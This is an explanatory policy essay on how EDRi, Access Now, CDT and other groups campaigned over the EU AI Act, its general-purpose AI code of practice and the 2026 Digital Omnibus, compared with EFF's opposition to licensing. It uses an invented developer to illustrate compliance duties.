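When EFF warned Congress against a licensing commission in 2023, its European allies had already campaigned for two years for more checks on AI before anyone sells or uses it. In November 2021, 115 organizations asked the EU to strengthen the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed that April. EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups drafted the joint statement, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*.

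### The 2021 statement

The signers wanted an outright EU ban on using AI for biometric identification in public places, social scoring (rating people's general trustworthiness), emotion recognition, predicting who will commit crimes, and profiling migrants to assess the risk they pose.

They also wanted duties for the organizations that use AI, because the Commission's draft put most of the burden on the companies that sell it. Under their proposal, a welfare office using a high-risk system would have had to assess its effect on people's rights, publish the assessment and list the system in a public database. Someone the system turned down could have demanded an explanation and gone to court, whereas Idaho's Medicaid participants had to sue to see the formula that cut their budgets.

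EDRi had given more detail that August in its *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), to which Access Now and the American group EPIC contributed. EDRi complained of the draft's "tendency toward de-regulation," because the vast majority of the rules applied only to a narrow set of high-risk systems. It asked legislators to delete an exemption that let authorities skip the pre-sale check on grounds of public security. It also feared that a uniform EU law would stop individual countries from adopting stronger protections, much as American groups later feared preemption.

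The signers of the joint statement doubted that anyone could sort AI neatly into risk categories. They wrote that risk also depends on how a system is used and "cannot be fully determined in advance," so they wanted a way to add to the lists of banned and high-risk uses later. A licensing agency would have the same difficulty assessing a general-purpose model.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, also signed the statement. The ACLU and EFF did not, but they had no obvious reason to sign a statement about a European law. The Commission's draft had no special rules for general-purpose models because ChatGPT was still a year away. The signers were therefore not taking a position on frontier models.

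### How the AI Act differs from a license

The final Act, in force since August 2024, bans some of what the signers wanted banned, usually in a narrower form. For example, it prohibits emotion recognition only at work and in schools. It prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling.

The EU AI Act classifies most software for hiring, credit, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems in the EU only if the systems meet mandatory requirements, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. These cover areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Compliance must be checked before release, but in most cases the seller does the check and signs a declaration, and no official has to approve the product.

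General-purpose models have separate rules. The Georgetown research center CSET explains that developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations have transparency and copyright duties, and that those whose models exceed 10²⁵ must also deal with systemic risk. Dunmore, the imaginary developer, is in the second group because its training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is 20 times the higher threshold.

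Dunmore has to tell the Commission about the model, evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to models with systemic risk.

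Suppose Dunmore signs the code and wants to release its model on June 1. It must settle its safety framework by May 18, two weeks earlier, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It then tests the model and usually has outside evaluators test it as well. Under the code, 20 business days is a suitable evaluation period for most systemic risks. Dunmore compares the results with limits it set itself and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report justifying that decision before release.

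The AI Office does not have to approve the report, which is the main difference from a license. Dunmore can release on June 1 even if the office is slow or short of staff. The Commission can later tell Dunmore to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At €500 million in revenue, the maximum fine is €15 million by either measure, many times the $1 million maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

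Developers cannot recall open weights once they publish them, and the code lists delaying publication as one precaution they can take. It also includes a version of the marginal-risk test, since a developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one.

### The third draft of the code

More than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others contributed to the code, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, was one of the experts in charge of the drafting. Most of the dispute was over which risks a developer would always have to assess.

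The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix listed risks that developers could choose to consider, including risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment, sexual images of children, and fake sexual images of real people. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that discrimination had been on the compulsory list in the previous draft.

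After the change, a developer had to define levels of danger for each compulsory risk, including one at which it would not release the model, but it could skip this for discrimination. Outside assessors would not have made up for the omission, because they had to examine only the risks the developer had chosen.

The drafters relied mainly on the Act's definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They concluded that a risk counts only if it comes from those capabilities. On this reading, a frontier model's bias against women is not a systemic risk, because a small, old model can also prefer men's résumés.

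That is the marginal-risk test again, this time applied to the rights groups' own concerns. In 2024, CDT urged the US government to apply that test to open models. A year later, its European office objected to rules that judged discrimination in roughly the same way. The two positions are compatible, since a government should need more evidence to stop people from publishing a model than to make a developer test one. But the drafters did not invent the test as a way to exclude human rights.

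Their opponents could also cite the Act's text. The same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm, and a recital, which explains the law's purpose, mentions bias and discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the Act in the European Parliament, argued that such risks can also result from the number of people who use a model. They cited a letter in which the Act's lead negotiators rejected the drafters' reading.

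CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that some bias comes from advanced capabilities. It cites research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against it. If that holds for frontier models, this kind of discrimination would count as a risk even under the drafters' narrow test.

The drafters also thought that rights risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws." CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

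- The AI Act's main duties on finished products cover high-risk uses. A frontier model in a product outside those categories may escape them.
- The GDPR applies to some models and not others, depending on a case-by-case assessment.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and contains no assessment of fundamental rights.

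The hardest gap to fill is in the AI Act itself. Suppose a small company builds hiring software on Dunmore's model, and the model misreads answers in a regional dialect. The company must manage only the product risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving its customers adequate information. It can't retrain Dunmore's model, and under the third draft, Dunmore didn't even have to pass on what it had done to detect bias in its training data.

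The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators test once instead of in every vehicle. In an invented example, a test for dialect bias costs Dunmore €500,000, while a weaker test costs each of 1,000 companies that build on its model €50,000. Testing the model once would save €49.5 million and give better results. The comparison works less well when the harm depends on how a buyer uses the model. Dunmore can find out whether its model understands a dialect, but not whether an employer will reject everyone who scores below 70. Discrimination therefore needs testing at both stages, and the drafters' second reason is a better argument for adding rules for products than for leaving discrimination out of the code.

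Sixteen organizations and individuals, including CDT's European office, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, protested to the Commission in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. Another argument for the draft was that it would make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks set out to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way. They feared that the drafters were under pressure to cut the code down so that more companies would sign it. EDRi and Access Now did not sign the letter, though that doesn't show they disagreed with it. The signatories also included The Future Society, which works on the risks of advanced AI, so support was not limited to rights groups.

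Developers of open models disliked the draft for a different reason. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the draft's choice of compulsory risks and its weaker transparency rules would be hard on smaller organizations. Hugging Face had warned in earlier comments that work on the selected risks would take resources away from better-documented ones. This applies the old complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms to a company's compliance budget.

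### What changed in the final code

The final version, published on July 10, 2025, partly addressed the critics' objections. Developers must now list risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination and risks to privacy and free expression, and then determine which of the listed risks are systemic. The four risks from the third draft remain compulsory whatever the developer concludes.

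The code also still includes the narrow test, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Dunmore therefore has to consider whether its model discriminates in a way that poses a systemic risk, but unlike with hacking or loss of control, it can drop the subject if it concludes that less capable models discriminate just as much. The experts who wrote the chapter want the Commission to confirm that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. They had assumed that the rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

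This was a modest gain for the rights groups. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the descriptions of the four compulsory risks barely mention fundamental rights, except under manipulation. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, was more satisfied. He told the privacy association IAPP, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that developers had won "important concessions." CCIA Europe, a technology industry lobby group, said in *AI Act* (2025) that the code still imposed a "disproportionate burden."

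The value of this gain depends on the AI Office. Its staff can ask Dunmore why discrimination is no longer on the list, but the public may never see the answer, because developers send their reports to the office and the code doesn't require them to publish the reports in full.

### The campaign against the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules applied, the Commission proposed amending the Act through its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws with one bill on AI and another on data. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the AI bill as helping companies comply while leaving the Act's main provisions in place. EDRi and Access Now considered it deregulation and asked legislators to reject the whole bill.

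They were among 40 organizations that signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter* shortly before the final negotiations. The signers complained that the Commission had not produced an impact assessment or held an adequate public consultation. They also wanted to keep the public register intact and preserve the power of equality and human rights bodies to demand documents directly from companies.

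Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) urged the Parliament to vote it down, but the Parliament approved it on June 16 and the national governments did so on June 29, according to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups. It has been in force since July.

The biggest change delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will now start on August 2, 2028. There was a reasonable argument for waiting, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with Access Now, Amnesty and others, argues that the Commission should have fixed that problem with guidance and staff instead.

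EDRi argues more convincingly that the delay will be permanent for some systems. A system already on the market before the deadline may escape the full rules unless its maker changes it substantially. A company that starts selling a résumé screener in November 2027 could avoid duties that will apply to a competitor that starts a month later. This gives companies a reason to rush untested products to market, contrary to the Act's purpose.

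The campaign did save some safeguards. Under the Act, a company can decide that its product is not high-risk, even in a high-risk field, if for example it only sorts documents. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such companies to register. After protests, legislators kept the requirement, so the public can still find out that these products exist, but entries no longer have to list the countries where a product is sold or explain why the company decided it was not high-risk.

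Legislators also kept the requirement that public bodies and some companies assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights, a central demand of the 2021 statement. Those bodies and companies may now refer to their data protection assessments where the two overlap. EDRi accepts this in principle but worries that some will copy over a privacy review and ignore everything else. The groups lost on industrial machinery, which moved to separate product safety rules after pressure from industry and the German government. Those rules may keep a robot from crushing a worker's hand but not address software that sets the worker's pace or monitors breaks.

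The Omnibus makes it easier to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. EDRi fears that this will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. But bias testers need such data to compare demographic groups, so a strict privacy rule can prevent them from finding bias in a product. The Omnibus also limits reuse of the data and requires its deletion afterward, and these safeguards seem better than prohibiting its use for this purpose.

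The Omnibus also bans AI systems for making sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. A year earlier, the code's third draft had made considering these harms optional. The governments and the Parliament added the ban, which the Commission hadn't proposed, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. EDRi called the harms real and severe but criticized legislators for rushing the ban into a bill about simplification when the Act had its own procedure for adding prohibitions.

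Because of the delay, the high-risk rules begin 16 months after August 2, 2026, when the AI Office became able to enforce the rules on new general-purpose models. Until the high-risk rules begin, the EU can fine Dunmore under the Act for ignoring the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon, but it can't fine a company under the Act for selling badly tested hiring software. Discrimination and data protection law still apply. The rules for frontier models did not make the standards late, and EDRi blames the delay on industry, Germany and the Commission, not on people who worry about extinction, even though it looks as if catastrophic risk has displaced everyday harm.

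Critics on the other side think the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only postpone the problem. If Raposo is right, there will be pressure to weaken the rules again before December 2027. EDRi also expects this pressure, because companies have learned that they can get a law reopened before it applies.

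The separate bill on data is still going through the EU institutions. National governments agreed on their position in October 2026, which Rudl (2026) summarized in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* as more AI training and less data protection. On November 19, a broad coalition appealed to legislators again in *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by the French human rights group LDH.

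### Licensing and open models

EDRi and Access Now have campaigned for checks before release, but the 2021 statement, the 2026 open letter and EDRi's appeal against the Omnibus deal don't discuss licenses for frontier models or restrictions on open weights. Either group may have addressed these measures elsewhere, so the documents alone don't show whether they support or oppose them. Open weights could be a difficult subject for EDRi in particular, because the Free Software Foundation Europe, which promotes software that anyone can use and alter, contributed to its 2021 response.

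EDRi differs clearly from EFF on small companies. The Omnibus extends simplified duties to firms with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in annual revenue. EFF has often worried that regulation will crush small developers, but EDRi objected that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its products can do. Clearview AI supports EDRi's point, since it was a small company when it copied billions of photos. Both concerns are weaker for frontier models, because developers with high training costs tend to be large.

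### Why the groups differ across the Atlantic

Constitutional law explains part of the difference. American judges are suspicious of any license to publish, while the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows countries to license broadcasters and cinemas. A European group that asks for a check before release doesn't have to contend with a case like *Freedman v. Maryland*. The First Amendment gives EFF an argument that European groups lack, but American groups don't have to use it. In 2023 three of them, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, wanted companies to prove their systems harmless before release.

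What the groups ask for also depends on who the regulator is. In the United States, the Commerce Department has held the power to stop a model, and it used that power in June 2026 by confidential letter. Groups that expect officials to be vindictive will ask for less discretion. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission, which the groups criticize mainly for giving in to companies, not for punishing them. Groups that expect officials to be too weak will ask for stricter duties. Yet EFF rejected a licensing commission in 2023, three years before the letter, so its position can't have come from the Trump administration's conduct.

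Most of the apparent disagreement between EFF and the European groups comes from comparing their positions on different rules. EDRi and Access Now asked for checks on uses such as policing, hiring and welfare, and EFF also wants rules on uses. EFF objects to requiring a license to build or release a general-purpose model, which the EU has not adopted and the European groups were not asking for in 2021. The nearest European equivalent is the code of practice. CDT and its allies fought to widen what developers must assess under the code, but they did not ask for officials to approve each model.

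What the rule covers is therefore the best of the three explanations, though it doesn't explain why EFF and EPIC disagree about powerful models, since both are American and EPIC also helped with EDRi's response. A proposal in Brussels to license frontier models would be a much better test. EDRi would have to choose between its distrust of companies and its distrust of governments, and its members, who include EFF, might not agree.
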